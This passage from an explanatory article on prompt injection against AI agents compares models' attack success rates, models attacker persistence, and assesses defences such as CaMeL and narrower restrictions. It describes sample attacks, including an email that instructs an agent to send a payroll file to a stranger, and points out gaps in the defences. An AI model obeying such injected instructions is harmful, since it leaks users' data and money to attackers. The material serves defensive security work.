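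OpenAI's much lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05%, is for direct injections, whereas Gray Swan's benchmark tests indirect ones. The attacks in OpenAI's test came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to attack its other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train those models, so GPT-5.6 Sol had been trained against the same attacker that tested it.

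Training agents on more attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*. A large collection of attacks may be mostly variations on a single attack.

Even a single model's rate depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports the 7.03% for Opus 4.8, fourteen times its rate per attempt on the benchmark. That test used Shade, an automated attacker that adapts to its target. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan used Claude models as targets when training the version of Shade it used for indirect injection, and warns against using the results to compare models. An attacker trained against one company's models may miss weaknesses in another's.

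The two figures for a fixed message also come from Reflection AI, which tested eleven models with publicly downloadable weights, including its own Beam. Beam followed the message in 3.1% of attempts. The company then added a short instruction to treat tool results only as data. Inkling's rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% and Beam's to 0.3%, with little loss of ability on ordinary tasks. This is a worthwhile gain from a paragraph of text, but Deep and colleagues' written rules also worked well until the attacker had time to adapt.

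Protective software around the model can lower the attack success rate further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7% of the time, and in none of 129 scenarios once Anthropic added one check on incoming text and another on actions. This is encouraging but does not prove immunity, because if the scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

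These results are not final. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released two more models in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). PromptArmor claims that its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its own benchmark.

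### Why stopping 99% of attempts may not be enough

Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious emails, and the attacker can keep sending them. If each email has the same chance *p* of getting through, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01, the attacker's chances grow as follows.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
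|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Real attempts are not independent, as with the injections found on public web pages. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* describes a Gray Swan test in which attacks on an older Claude model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula, which assumes independence, would predict 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, so repeated attempts on them added little.

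An attacker can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of their checksum page, which succeeded 52% of the time on average. An attacker who tried three different versions would have succeeded about 96% of the time, compared with 89% under the formula, because they would not retry a version that had failed. Inventing a new pretext was much harder. Rahman and Kim wrote thirteen, and none worked in 130 trials.

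Independence matters less when the attacker has many targets. If an email has a 1% chance of working on each of 1,000 employees, it will work on ten of them on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If the outcomes are strongly correlated, the email will usually work on nobody and occasionally on almost everyone.

A company can make it harder for attackers to retry by limiting how many messages each sender may submit and by investigating blocked messages. This works better for a chatbot with user accounts than for an inbox that accepts email from anyone. If an attack could trigger an irreversible action, such as a cryptocurrency transfer, even a small chance of it succeeding may be too high.

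### CaMeL: deciding what to do before reading the email

In its 2026 edition, OWASP advises building systems so that "when the model is fooled—and it will be—nothing important breaks" (quoted in Rahman and Kim). CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, is one of the most thorough attempts to do this. The planner and reader in *The Framing Gap* are a simplified version of CaMeL.

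*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a defence with three parts. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies security rules before every tool call.

Suppose an employee types, "Send Dana the file she asks for in her latest email." Before anything opens the email, the privileged model writes a program along these lines:

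```
email = latest_email(sender="Dana")
name  = quarantined_model(email, "Which file does she want?")
file  = find_file(name)
send_email(to=contacts["Dana"], attachment=file)
```

Dana's email includes a forwarded message from a stranger with an instruction to send the company's payroll file to the stranger's address. An ordinary agent might follow it, but here the program has no step that sends anything to the stranger, and the quarantined model cannot add one.

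The instruction can still influence the value that the quarantined model returns, for example by making it name the payroll file instead of the one Dana wanted. The interpreter records that this name came from an email and that Dana's address came from the employee's contacts. If the company has a rule that a file may go only to people who already have permission to open it, the interpreter checks Dana's permissions and blocks the payroll file if she lacks access. If she has access, she receives the wrong file, but no data leaks.

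Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to send the file to "the address in Dana's email". The stranger's text could then supply the address. Because the interpreter has recorded where the address came from, it can refuse to send the file or ask the employee to confirm the recipient. Without that record, it could not distinguish the stranger's address from any other.

#### What it costs and what it leaves open

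Sources differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that it stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss modest. Rahman and Kim say the loss was substantially larger on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. Such tasks are the design's main weakness. A program written in advance suits "send Dana the file", but not "do whatever this customer's email asks", because the steps depend on what the email says.

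Somebody also has to write rules strict enough to stop the payroll file from being sent out. If the rules are too strict, the employee has to approve so many harmless actions that they may stop reading the requests.

There is still little evidence that these defences hold against attackers who adapt to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested another defence that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. Ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%, so adapting gave the attacker no advantage. But these results are preliminary, come from only three runs and have not been peer reviewed, and the paper leaves the same test of CaMeL to future work.

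CaMeL also assumes that the user's request really came from the user. In SearchLeak and Claudy Day, the attacker's text arrived as the victim's prompt, so the privileged model would have written a program to carry out the attacker's request. CaMeL doesn't secure the web page that displays the answer either. If a quarantined model read a stranger's email together with private files, it could still put private text in an image address. To prevent that leak, the interpreter would have to apply its rules to the displayed answer as well, or the page would have to not load the image.

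Microsoft has developed a related design, FIDES, which also controls how information moves through an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### What simpler restrictions cost

Most developers could add narrower limits without rebuilding their agents. Escaping HTML in replies has almost no downside, but other measures take away something that users or developers want.

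| Measure | A case it would have affected | What it costs | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load no remote images | EchoLeak | Replies cannot show pictures or charts from other sites | Get a user to click a link, or use a tool that opens addresses |
| Accept only typed arguments | Semantic Kernel's hotel search | Developers must define the permitted values, and unusual requests fail | Request a harmful action with valid values |
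| Fix the recipients | Bankrbot | The owner must approve each new recipient separately | Send money or data to someone already on the list |
| Use separate credentials | Cline | Maintainers have more accounts and tokens to manage | Misuse whatever the stolen credential allows |

Software accepts a typed argument only in a set form, such as a date, a whole number or a city from a list. This restriction works well for a hotel search, which has a limited number of cities, but can do little for the body of an email, where any text may be legitimate.

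Fixed recipients suit a company that pays the same suppliers every month, but they work less well for a customer-service agent that has to write to people it has never dealt with. Such an agent could instead reply only to the address that opened the ticket and read only that customer's records. An attacker could then make it disclose only the attacker's own data, but the agent could no longer compare similar complaints from different customers.

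Separate credentials place no burden on users, but they need ongoing maintenance. Each token needs an owner, an expiry date and a test that revoking it works. Cline's maintainers deleted the wrong token even though they had only three to replace.
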